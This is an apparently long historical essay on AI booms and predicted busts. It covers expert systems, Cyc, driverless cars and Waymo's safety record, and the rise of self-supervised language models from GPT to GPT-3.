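| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | Half right. The project missed many of its goals, but the government stayed in computing |
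| Every start-up fails | Wrong. Of 13 firms that Phillips profiled, most survived in some form in 1999 |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other companies lose interest | Too strong. Texas Instruments kept its Lisp machine until 1991, and Digital was still running XCON in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Exaggerated. Grants became harder to win, but the field kept going |
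| Everybody renames their projects | Largely right. Rules became "business logic", and neural network researchers preferred "machine learning" |

The prediction got the direction right on nearly every point, but Haigh is too generous when he writes that by the end of the decade the apocalypse was happening "just as described". Universities seem to have carried on much as before. In *Between the Booms*, Haigh himself reports no evidence that they dropped their AI courses or that established researchers left the field in large numbers. The start-ups faded over decades instead of failing together. Senator follows four of the leading firms to the present and finds that none still exists.

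The panellists disagreed about how disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank of Yale, who had his own AI company, told the audience to worry about big business and ignore the press. Large companies were filling their new AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. Schank expected that when these groups produced little, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, who would then lose faith in AI.

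John McDermott thought customers were more sensible than that. He expected those disappointed by a system to learn what the technology could do and try again. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the AI companies, but thought government funding would hold steady and probably grow.

Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about the government. Schank described the buyers more accurately, since companies did struggle to find people who could use what they had bought. There is less evidence for the next step in his account, in which executives called the Pentagon to say that something was wrong. DARPA had little need of that warning, because it had watched its own vehicle project fail.

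An audience member asked the panel to name working expert systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott listed several but admitted that he didn't know how much most of them were used or what they saved. He expected the list to be much longer in a few years. Five years later R1, also known as XCON, was still the most widely publicised example.

### Cyc and common sense

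Expert systems were brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. A doctor who sees a patient's age entered as 200 knows it is a typing error, but a program with rules only about infections might still recommend a dose. Programmers could add a rule about ages, but then they would need another about weights, and so on with no obvious end.

Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, wanted to write down all this everyday knowledge once, for every program to share. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected that Cyc would then know enough to read books and newspapers and learn the rest by itself.

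The money for Cyc came from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industrial consortium that the US government sponsored to compete with Japan. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those numbers may describe the whole consortium. 400 people would have finished 2,000 person-years of work in five years, but Cyc was far from finished when MCC began to fall apart in 1994. A private company took over Cyc and has since expanded it to 30 million rules.

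Lenat predicted that after an enormous amount of typing, Cyc could start learning from ordinary text. Money could pay for the typing, but nobody knew whether any amount of it would get Cyc to that point. It never did, at least not on the scale Lenat hoped for. Haigh says this was partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to build. This is XCON's maintenance problem on a much larger scale, since 30 million rules make about 450 trillion pairs that could conflict, and the rules cover everything from cooking to physics.

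The Cyc project could be funded for decades without anyone being able to say that its forecast had failed, because if the program couldn't yet read for itself, it might just need more rules.

### Why databases prospered

Many of the usual explanations for the collapse would fit almost any young industry. Phillips blames professors who had never run a business, salesmen who talked about the technology instead of the customer's problem, and inflated expectations in the press. Haigh provides a check on such explanations by comparing expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and let users combine it in new ways.

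Relational databases began in much the same way as expert systems and at roughly the same time, as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections turned them into products. Researchers in both fields won Turing Awards, computing's highest prize. But database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

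So academic origins and bold claims can't have been enough to make expert systems fail. A more likely cause is the work that customers had to do after buying the software. A company that bought a database already had the names, orders and salaries to put in it, but buyers of an expert system "shell", an inference engine without any rules, had to get the rules from their own experts. They also had to connect the result to their other software, which was hardly ever written in Lisp, and Lisp programmers were rare and expensive. Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s ever went into use.

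Many vendors ended up doing the work for their customers. This made them consultants, whose income grows only as fast as they can hire, but their investors had paid for software companies that could sell the same product to many customers.

Databases are also easier to extend. Adding a customer to a table normally leaves the other records unchanged, whereas adding a rule to an expert system can change what existing rules do. Successful systems of both kinds therefore become more valuable as they grow, but expert systems also become harder to change.

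Even a good expert system might save little labour, because it often handled only a small part of a job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis. If a doctor spends 10% of the day on diagnosis (an invented figure), a perfect diagnostic program frees at most 10% of the day, and somebody still has to type in the symptoms.

Demand also differed, since every large company already kept records and knew it needed to. A comparison of only two technologies can't prove which of these differences mattered most, but it does weaken the idea that hype alone brings on a winter. Rules turned out to be quite useful once they stopped being a separate product, and Oracle and other database vendors built them into their own software.

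### Senator's comparison with language models

In a paper written around September 2025, Senator asks what the expert systems boom can teach researchers about the present one. He sees language models as another way of getting human knowledge into a computer, except that the models learn it from text on the internet. In both booms, one technique took over the field. The main American AI conference published one paper with "large language model" or "LLM" in its title in 2022 and 264 in 2025. Applications lagged behind research both times, and both booms needed special hardware.

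He also lists differences. Today's boom is far larger, with corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024. The special hardware now comes from some of the world's richest companies and works with other computing equipment, whereas Lisp machines came from small firms that sold them mainly to research laboratories. A language model's knowledge is much broader than any set of rules, but nobody has checked it, and it is very hard to inspect.

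Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways:

- **Disillusionment:** expectations go unmet, funding dries up and people avoid the name. He puts expert systems here.
- **Realism:** the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and use it as one component among many.
- **Explosion:** the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

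He hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than the extremes, though he doesn't rule out an explosion.

The analogy between expert systems and language models is weakest on the problem that did most damage to expert systems, which was supplying them with knowledge. A company that bought a shell got a program with no knowledge in it, and had to hire people to interview experts and write thousands of rules before it was useful. A language model already has broad knowledge when the customer first opens it, which by Haigh's comparison makes it look more like a database than an expert system. The two are similar in that companies still have to connect the model to their own records and check its work, and Senator cites a finding that 95% of corporate pilots with generative AI were failing. But a failed pilot is much cheaper to abandon or repeat than a rule base that took years to write.

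Nvidia may even resemble the companies that beat Symbolics more than it resembles Symbolics. Symbolics lost because the makers of general-purpose machines sold far more of them and could spend more on development. In the present boom, Nvidia has the sales and the research budget. A rival could still undercut it, but would start with lower sales and less to spend on development, as Symbolics did.

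Senator deliberately omits the debate about what language models will be able to do. That is reasonable in a short historical paper, but it excludes the evidence that would help most in choosing between his endings. The expert systems industry spent the 1980s pointing to XCON. Since Senator wrote, Alpöge has used Claude to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and nothing in the earlier boom resembles that.

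His three endings also mix up what happens to the money with what happens to the technology. He counts the internet as an explosion, although it had "growing pains" after the hype of the late 1990s, when many investors lost their money. Expert systems ended in disillusionment for the people who sold them, but some of their rules became part of ordinary business software, an outcome much closer to realism. An investor in Symbolics and a programmer at Oracle could have given opposite but accurate accounts of how the boom ended.

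## Driverless cars and the bust predicted in 2016 to 2018

AI's next boom came from deep learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals at ImageNet, a contest in naming the objects in photographs. Within a few years carmakers were promising cars that would drive themselves. In December 2016 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* on his blog Overcoming Bias, predicting that this boom would end like the earlier ones.

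### Hanson's pipes

Hanson compared deep learning to an innovation in pipes. An innovation that made every kind of pipe cheaper could be worth as much as the world now spends on pipes. One that helped only the very largest pipes would allow dramatic demonstrations but be worth much less, because most of the value of pipes is in the small ones.

He thought deep learning was like the innovation for large pipes. Companies already used their data to make predictions, and most of the value came from simple methods applied to small datasets. Deep learning needed a lot of data and skilled staff, so it suited only a few big problems. Hanson's most popular tweet quoted a computer scientist who thought that most firms asking for advanced AI "just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". (Linear regression fits a straight line to data and is more than a century old.)

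Fashion could make this worse. Managers who didn't understand deep learning were pushing their staff to use it on small problems, where it did worse than older methods. As an invented example, suppose companies earn $100 billion a year from prediction, $80 billion from small applications and $20 billion from large ones. If deep learning makes the large applications 30% more valuable, companies gain $6 billion. If misuse makes the small ones 5% less valuable, companies lose $4 billion, which leaves a net gain of $2 billion. Hanson didn't say whether the real net effect was a gain or a loss.

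He was mainly arguing against a much bigger claim, the 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that about 47% of US employment was at risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They were estimating which jobs computers could technically do, but an employer may have good reasons to keep a person in one of those jobs.

Hanson proposed testing claims this large against revenue and share prices. A technology on its way to doing half of all work would create value equal to a large part of the world economy, and its sellers would collect a similar share of the world's income. If that had begun, many kinds of business should already have been earning huge new revenue, and share prices in the field should have risen far more than they had. Instead, he was hearing that most attempts to use the new methods produced less value than the old methods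 would have.

Hanson accepted that driverless cars might be one of the few big successes. But replacing most drivers within a few decades would still fit the historical pattern, because automation has replaced other jobs that quickly before. To break the pattern, automation would have to replace another ten occupations of the same size in the same period. Drivers are roughly 3% of US workers, so all eleven occupations would make up about 33% of jobs, which is still less than half. Hanson concluded that to the extent the boom relied on hopes of remaking the economy in two decades, it "must soon bust".

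Hanson gave a more general reason in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that most of the value of tools in industry and education comes from many specialised ones, and he expected intelligence to work the same way. He thought human-level AI was at least a century off. He said that people in every earlier boom had also been amazed by demonstrations, and that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was in line with the jumps of the previous 70 years.

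### Piekniewski's signs of winter

By May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher, thought the decline had started. Some of the evidence in Piekniewski (2018), *AI winter is well on its way*, is very thin. For example, he counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, and found they had fallen from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 a day in early 2018.

Piekniewski's argument about compute was better. OpenAI had published a chart of the compute used to train well-known AI systems as evidence of how well deep learning scales, but he thought it showed the opposite. Image classifiers had more or less stopped improving by the time they used 100 times AlexNet's compute. Most of the systems that used far more were built to play games, like AlphaGo Zero, and could generate their own training data through simulated play. Outside games, he argued, extra compute helped little unless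 the amount of data also grew about tenfold.

That plateau was partly due to the test's upper limit. No classifier can score above 100% on ImageNet, and Piekniewski called it "effectively solved", so scores would have levelled off even if the methods were still improving. His condition about data was the more important part of the argument, because it left open what would happen if somebody found a way to use much more data.

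Piekniewski thought driverless cars had done the most damage to deep learning's reputation. Nvidia had promoted an "end-to-end" approach, in which a single network turns camera images directly into driving commands. According to the records companies filed with California, Nvidia's test car couldn't go ten miles without a person taking over. Piekniewski attributed this to how little information a steering command contains compared with a camera image. A one-megapixel colour image is 3 million numbers, but its label might be a single steering angle. With so little guidance, the network can easily pick up accidental patterns.

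Piekniewski wanted networks to learn by predicting everything they would perceive, as well as the right action. Two weeks after his post, OpenAI released GPT, a language model that learned by predicting text.

### What the carmakers promised

In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said a fully autonomous car would be on the roads in 2018, according to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. Tesla sold customers a self-driving option before the software existed. It also promised a driverless coast-to-coast trip and missed the date. Musk said in February 2018 that Tesla could have made the trip, but only with specialised code that worked on that one route.

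On 16 August 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised that the company would be "mass-producing vehicles with full autonomy in five years" (Gritzinger, 2016, *‘Driver Not Required’ by 2021, Ford Says*). The car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would start out in ride-hailing services (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*).

General Motors chose an earlier date. In November 2017 its president, Dan Ammann, told investors that at the current rate of progress the company would be ready "in large scale, in the most complex environments, in 2019" (*GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*, The Drive). That week in San Francisco, reporters saw test cars from GM's driverless unit, Cruise, which had trouble with double-parked vehicles and traffic cones (*GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US in 2019*,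 CGTN, 2017).

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Piekniewski was struck that, according to the investigators' preliminary report, the software had spent several seconds trying to classify the object ahead as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle, although the right response in every case was to avoid hitting it.

None of the three carmakers kept its promise. In October 2022 Ford announced that it would close Argo AI, the driverless car company it owned jointly with Volkswagen. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and reported a net loss of $827 million for the quarter, according to Lienert and White (2022). Jim Farley, who now ran Ford, told investors that the industry had put an estimated $100 billion or more into driverless cars and that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale", according to Ford's *Earnings Call Transcript*. Ford's technology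 chief, Doug Field, said that a robotaxi for dense cities was "harder than putting a man on the moon", as Fortune (2022) reported. Uber had already given up on driverless cars, according to Covering Companies (2022). GM at first put more money into Cruise, but it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

### Why rare situations are hard

A driverless car can handle ordinary traffic and still be unsafe, because there are so many kinds of unusual event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds and each turns up once in 10 million miles on average. A car then meets something unusual about every 1,000 miles. After the company's fleet has driven 10 million miles, the chance that it has never met a given kind is e⁻¹, or 37%. About 3,700 kinds are still new to the fleet, and its cars meet one of them about every 2,700 miles.

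After 50 million miles, only 0.7% of the kinds of rare event have not yet been seen, and a car meets a new kind every 150,000 miles. This estimate is still optimistic, because it assumes that all kinds are equally rare and that a car can learn to handle each one after meeting it once. The rarest events take much longer to appear, and a network that learns from labelled examples usually needs many examples of each kind.

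Test cars carry safety drivers, who take over when something goes wrong. In 2018 Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that launching driverless cars in the early 2020s would require these interventions to fall by more than 60% every year. Popular Science put the actual reduction at 20% in some years and under 10% in others. Five years of 60% reductions would leave 1% of the original interventions, an improvement that would take almost 21 years at 20% a year.

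Moore's pessimism was reasonable, but Waymo got round the problem, partly by choosing an easier task. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation by levels. At Level 2, a person has to supervise the car all the time. At Level 4, the car drives itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions. At Level 5, it can drive anywhere in any conditions, and no such car exists. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and drive in cities the company has mapped in advance, with remote staff to help when they get stuck.

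A fleet that stays in one city encounters fewer kinds of unusual events, but it encounters each kind more often. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 kinds occur in Phoenix, and each occurs there once every million miles, the fleet learns as much about them from 5 million miles in Phoenix as from 50 million miles spread across the country.

The technology also improved. Lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses, became much cheaper. Neural networks got better at predicting what other road users will do next, and they can learn this from the fleet's recordings without human labels, because the recordings show what those road users did. Engineers also recreate rare events in simulation with as many variations as they like, so the software can learn much more from a single real example than it used to. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these improvements contributed.

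### Waymo's record to the end of 2026

Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Weekly rides had doubled roughly every five months, and eWeek suggested that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. But growth slowed, and in November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By then the company operated in 15 US cities (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

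By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's own analysis found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also found about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human rate.

The human figure for injury crashes is adjusted upward because people don't report about 32% of these crashes to the police. The adjustment increases Waymo's advantage, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. There is less evidence about deaths. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles before luck became an unlikely explanation for its record.

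*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers reviewed crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to the company's own figure. Its rate of all reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

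Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and cars. This problem matters more for the IIHS study, whose data end in 2024. But Waymo's serious crashes have seldom looked like driving errors. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the worst crashes from the months before mid-2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

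Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company's biggest problems in 2026 were on freeways. It began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides nationwide after cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because the software couldn't recognise construction zones or closed ramps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

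Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and its cars again entered closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November. One Waymo also tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. It then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police gave hand signals. The other was for entering closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

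None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week earlier in the year, which works out at about one incident every 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile was higher, since most of the service runs on city streets. Even that rate is low enough that a company could test for a long time without seeing the problem. But human drivers deal with roadworks every day. Nine years after Cruise's cars had trouble with traffic cones, cars from Waymo, the industry leader, still couldn't reliably tell when a lane was closed.

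### How the predictions turned out

Hanson's claim about driving jobs has held up. Waymo gives half a million rides a week, or about 111 per vehicle. If we guess that a full-time taxi driver gives 100 rides a week, the fleet does the work of about 5,000 drivers. Millions of Americans drive for a living, so this is far below the limits of past automation. Frey and Osborne's longer deadline is 2033, but the number of jobs lost won't show whether they were right, because they were estimating what computers could do.

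Hanson's revenue test is useful for checking whether an economic transformation has already started, but it is a poor guide to whether one is coming. An industry that earns 0.1% of world income and doubles every year would reach 51% after nine years, yet it would look small for most of that time. At an assumed fare of $20 a ride, Waymo's 10,000 weekly rides in 2023 would have brought in about $10 million a year, after the industry had spent $100 billion. Three and a half years later the service was at least 50 times bigger. But half a million rides a week would still bring in only about $520 million a year at that fare, before costs, so Farley's complaint about profits still has some force.

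The bust that Hanson expected soon had not come by the end of the decade. He had assumed that each use of deep learning would need its own large dataset and its own specialists, which was mostly true in 2016. Language models changed this, because a company can train one model at great expense and let millions of people use it for small tasks. That is much closer to an innovation for pipes of every size. His warning about fashion has held up better, given the failure rate of corporate AI pilots that Senator cites.

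Piekniewski was right that the carmakers would miss their dates and that networks needed to learn by prediction. But he was wrong to treat the state of driverless cars as a sign of what would happen to AI as a whole. The driverless car business had something like a winter of its own, as Argo closed and Uber and GM left. Researchers and investors in the rest of AI didn't depend on that business, since deep learning was also improving translation, speech recognition and photo search. In the 1980s, by contrast, most AI companies sold expert systems or the tools to build them, so disappointment with expert systems hit nearly all of them.

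Bayesian Investor, a blog, had guessed that AI's cycles would become shorter and milder because research was moving from universities to companies, which find out sooner whether something works. Driverless cars only partly support this. Ford stopped the year after it missed its deadline, but Waymo took 11 years to open to the public, and its owner, Alphabet, could keep funding it from Google's large advertising profits.

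How late the technology was depends on the promise. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix a year before Ford's deadline, though on a small scale. GM promised a large service in difficult cities by 2019, and a rival company achieved that around 2025. The fully autonomous car Musk promised still doesn't exist, if that means a car that can drive anywhere.

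## Unsupervised learning, the breakthrough that forecasters said was missing

Many researchers already agreed with Piekniewski when he argued in 2018 that networks should learn by prediction. In *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, Loukides (2016) had called it a truism of the field that the next big step was moving from supervised to unsupervised learning, which was still an unsolved problem.

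The best-known advocate of unsupervised learning was Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and taught at New York University. In a September 2016 talk, *Obstacles to progress in AI*, he said that significant progress would require "breakthroughs in unsupervised/predictive learning", as well as in reasoning, attention and memory. In the abstract of another talk, *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, he said the challenge of AI research "for the next decade" was learning from data without human annotation.

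### LeCun's cake

In December 2016 LeCun said at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is most of the cake. He compared supervised learning to the icing and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) gives the full quotation.

In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, LeCun compared learning methods by how much information they give a network. He estimated that a reward provides a few bits once in a while, a human label provides 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the next frames of a video provides millions. He warned that these millions of bits are unreliable.

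The lower figure for labels matches a label that picks one of 1,000 categories, which carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, had 60 million adjustable weights and learned from about a million labelled images, so its labels supplied at most about 10 million bits, or one bit for every six weights. AlexNet worked anyway, so a network doesn't need a bit per weight, but LeCun expected that much larger networks would have to be trained to predict much more.

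Hinton had long made a similar argument about people. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, which leaves 10⁵ connections to set per second. No teacher can give corrections that fast, so Hinton concluded that most of the information must come from the senses.

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind, who favoured reinforcement learning, replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. They thought a program could get many reward signals from its experience instead of a few. Loukides objected that children get constant correction from parents and teachers. He thought AI researchers were neglecting transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned from one task to another.

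### Why labels were the limit

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Paying people one cent to label each token would have cost $3 billion. A worker labelling one token every two seconds would label 3.6 million in a 2,000-hour year, so the job would have taken about 83,000 person-years.

A good system for one language task typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. At ten cents each, 100,000 examples cost $10,000. A bank that wants to sort a million customer complaints can easily afford this, but nobody would pay it for feedback on one short story, and people want help with a huge number of tasks like that. The need for labels was therefore a much greater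 obstacle to general systems than to narrow ones.

Some labels were free because people had produced them for other reasons. For example, a network could learn translation from the millions of sentences that people had already translated.

Networks that learned from labels also tended to pick up shortcuts. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 models on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a program must find the answer to a question in a short passage. When they added a misleading sentence to each passage, such as one about a made-up quarterback in a made-up championship, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

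### Hinton and Marcus lose patience

In September 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the training method he had helped introduce in 1986. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) quotes him as saying, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Other scientists at the conference he was attending thought back-propagation still had a central role. Briggs's *What Neural Nets Really Are* quotes him as saying in the same interview that unsupervised learning probably "means getting rid of back-propagation". Back-propagation needs an error to send back through the network, and at the time that error usually came from comparing the network's answer with a human label.

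Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was more pessimistic. His 2018 paper, *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns about the technique, starting with how much data it needs. He invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. He wrote that people can use the word correctly after hearing the definition once, but that deep learning had no way to learn from a definition.

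Marcus blamed a deeper problem, which he had demonstrated in 1997 with a simple task. He trained small networks to repeat a number written in binary, and showed them only even numbers. When he tested them on 15 (1111), they answered 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never seen an example in which the last digit should be 1. Marcus concluded that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail on cases that don't.

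Marcus therefore doubted that unsupervised learning would be enough. He thought systems that learned from video would still need huge amounts of data, and he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". He preferred to combine deep learning with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. He also feared another AI winter, and thought disappointment with driverless cars could set it off.

### Autoencoders, adversarial networks and blurry video

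Researchers had been working on unsupervised learning for years. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues trained a deep network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before using any labels, which helped revive interest in neural networks. But AlexNet was trained without this stage in 2012, and most researchers dropped it.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. For example, it might turn the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into 30 numbers and back again. Researchers hoped that a good code would capture what mattered about the picture. But the usual measure of error treats all pixels alike, so leaving out a bird that covers 1% of a photograph adds much less to the error than getting the colour of the sky slightly wrong.

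LeCun put more hope in video, where the next frame supplies the right answer without human labelling. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a pixel on the left will be white (1) if it rolls left and black (0) if it rolls right. A network that predicts 1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. If it predicts 0.5, its squared error is always 0.25. Training therefore favours grey (0.5), even though the pixel will be either white or black. With thousands of uncertain pixels, the result is a blur, which LeCun (2022) describes as the average of all plausible predictions.

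Generative adversarial networks, invented in 2014, offered a way to avoid the blur. A generator network makes an image, and a discriminator network learns to tell these images from real ones. The discriminator can easily spot grey smears, so the generator has to produce one sharp possibility. In his 2017 slides, LeCun described adversarial training as the key to prediction under uncertainty, but admitted that for video "we are far from a complete solution". The two networks were hard to keep in balance. Adversarial networks eventually made very realistic faces, but they didn't become a general method for learning about the world.

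NYU Tandon's *“The Revolution Will Not be Supervised” Promises Facebook's Yann LeCun* reports a talk at NYU in which LeCun described how babies come to find a floating toy car surprising after six to eight months of watching the world. He wanted machines to learn common sense the same way. By 2019 he had begun to say "self-supervised" instead of "unsupervised", because the answers come from the data. He acknowledged that the approach did not yet work very well for video.

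Google's Word2vec (2013) had been a partial success with text. It gave each word a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, so that words with similar meanings got similar lists. But a word had the same list in every sentence, so the list for the Russian word *kletka*, which the machine translators of the 1960s had gotten wrong, would mix its two meanings, "cell" and "cage".

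### How next-word prediction works

The method that finally worked had a very simple task, which was to predict the next word of a text. A network reads the words so far and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. Training then compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next. If the text has T words, written x₁ to x_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁ … x_(t−1)).

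The sum runs over all T positions. The term p(x_t | x₁ … x_(t−1)) is the probability the network gave to the correct word, given all the words before it. If the network gives the correct word a probability of 1, that position adds nothing to the loss, because log 1 = 0.

Take the text "Mice live in cages", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Correct word | Probability | −log p |
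|---|---|---|
| Mice | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| live | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| cages | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The last column adds up to 12.90, so the loss is 12.90 / 4 = 3.23. Researchers often convert this into perplexity, e^L, which here is about 25. On average, the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely words.

The network produces a raw score for each word, then converts the scores into probabilities. To correct the network, training raises the score of "cages" with a strength of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and lowers the score of every other word with a strength equal to that word's probability. Back-propagation works out how each weight contributed to the scores and adjusts it slightly. If the probability of "cages" rises to 0.2, the loss falls to 3.05. The program repeats this billions of times with more text.

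Predicting the next word removes Hinton's worry about labels, because the next word provides the error that back-propagation needs. It also avoids the blur, because when "left" and "right" seem equally likely to come next, a network can give each a probability of 50% instead of averaging them. This is possible because the vocabulary is small. GPT, the first model in the series that led to GPT-3, chose between roughly 40,000 tokens. To do the same for a black-and-white video frame of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, a network would have to spread its probability over 256¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible frames, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

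Predicting the next word well takes some knowledge of what the text is about. Knowing something about mice, for example, helps a model guess "cages" instead of "cells". Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested whether a model picked up such knowledge before any training on labelled examples in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper that introduced GPT. To classify a film review as favourable or unfavourable, they appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. The model's scores on this and similar tests rose steadily during pre-training.

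### GPT, BERT and GPT-3

GPT used the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. As a transformer processes each word, it uses an operation called attention, which draws on the earlier words and gives the most weight to the relevant ones. Older networks for text carried a running summary from word to word and tended to lose details from much earlier in the text.

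| Model | Weights | Training text | Task | To use it for a new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (June 2018) | About 110 million | More than 7,000 unpublished books | Predict the next token | Train further on labelled examples |
| BERT (October 2018) | Up to 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Fill in hidden tokens | Train further on labelled examples |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | Predict the next token | Describe the job, with up to about 100 examples |

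After pretraining, OpenAI gave GPT a short second round of training on labelled examples for each task. GPT then beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the previous best system. But on one small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT scored 56%, below an older system's 61.7%.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, thought it was a mistake to predict a word using only the words before it. In "Mice live in ___ made of wire", the words after the gap help a lot. They trained their model at Google to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens in a text, using the context on both sides. Each pass through 3.3 billion words provided roughly 500 million predictions to learn from, and the text already contained the answers. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a marker.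 Because the marker never appears in ordinary text, they replaced 10% of the chosen tokens with a random word instead and left another 10% unchanged.

BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT. On the small dataset where GPT had done badly, BERT scored 70.1% after training on only 2,500 labelled examples. It also set a record on SQuAD's standard questions, but that doesn't show it could answer correctly when the text included misleading sentences.

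GPT and BERT still needed a labelled dataset for every new task. With GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove this requirement. The user described a task in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples, and the model continued the text without any change to its weights. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, compared with 68.0% for the previous best. Other researchers had recently cited slow progress on LAMBADA to argue against continuing to scale up hardware and datasets. Much of the test had accidentally ended up in GPT-3's training data, but Brown and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to the score.

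GPT-3's results were uneven. It answered 71.2% of the questions in one trivia test, more than a specialised system that could look things up. On another set of factual questions it got 29.9%, against the specialised system's 44.5%. It also did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and inference. But it could use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition, which is essentially what Marcus had said deep learning had no way to do.

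Marcus was still right about how much data training requires. If a child hears 10 million words a year (a rough guess), a ten-year-old has heard about 100 million, and GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 times as much text. But OpenAI had to do this training only once, and users could then give the model new tasks with very little data.

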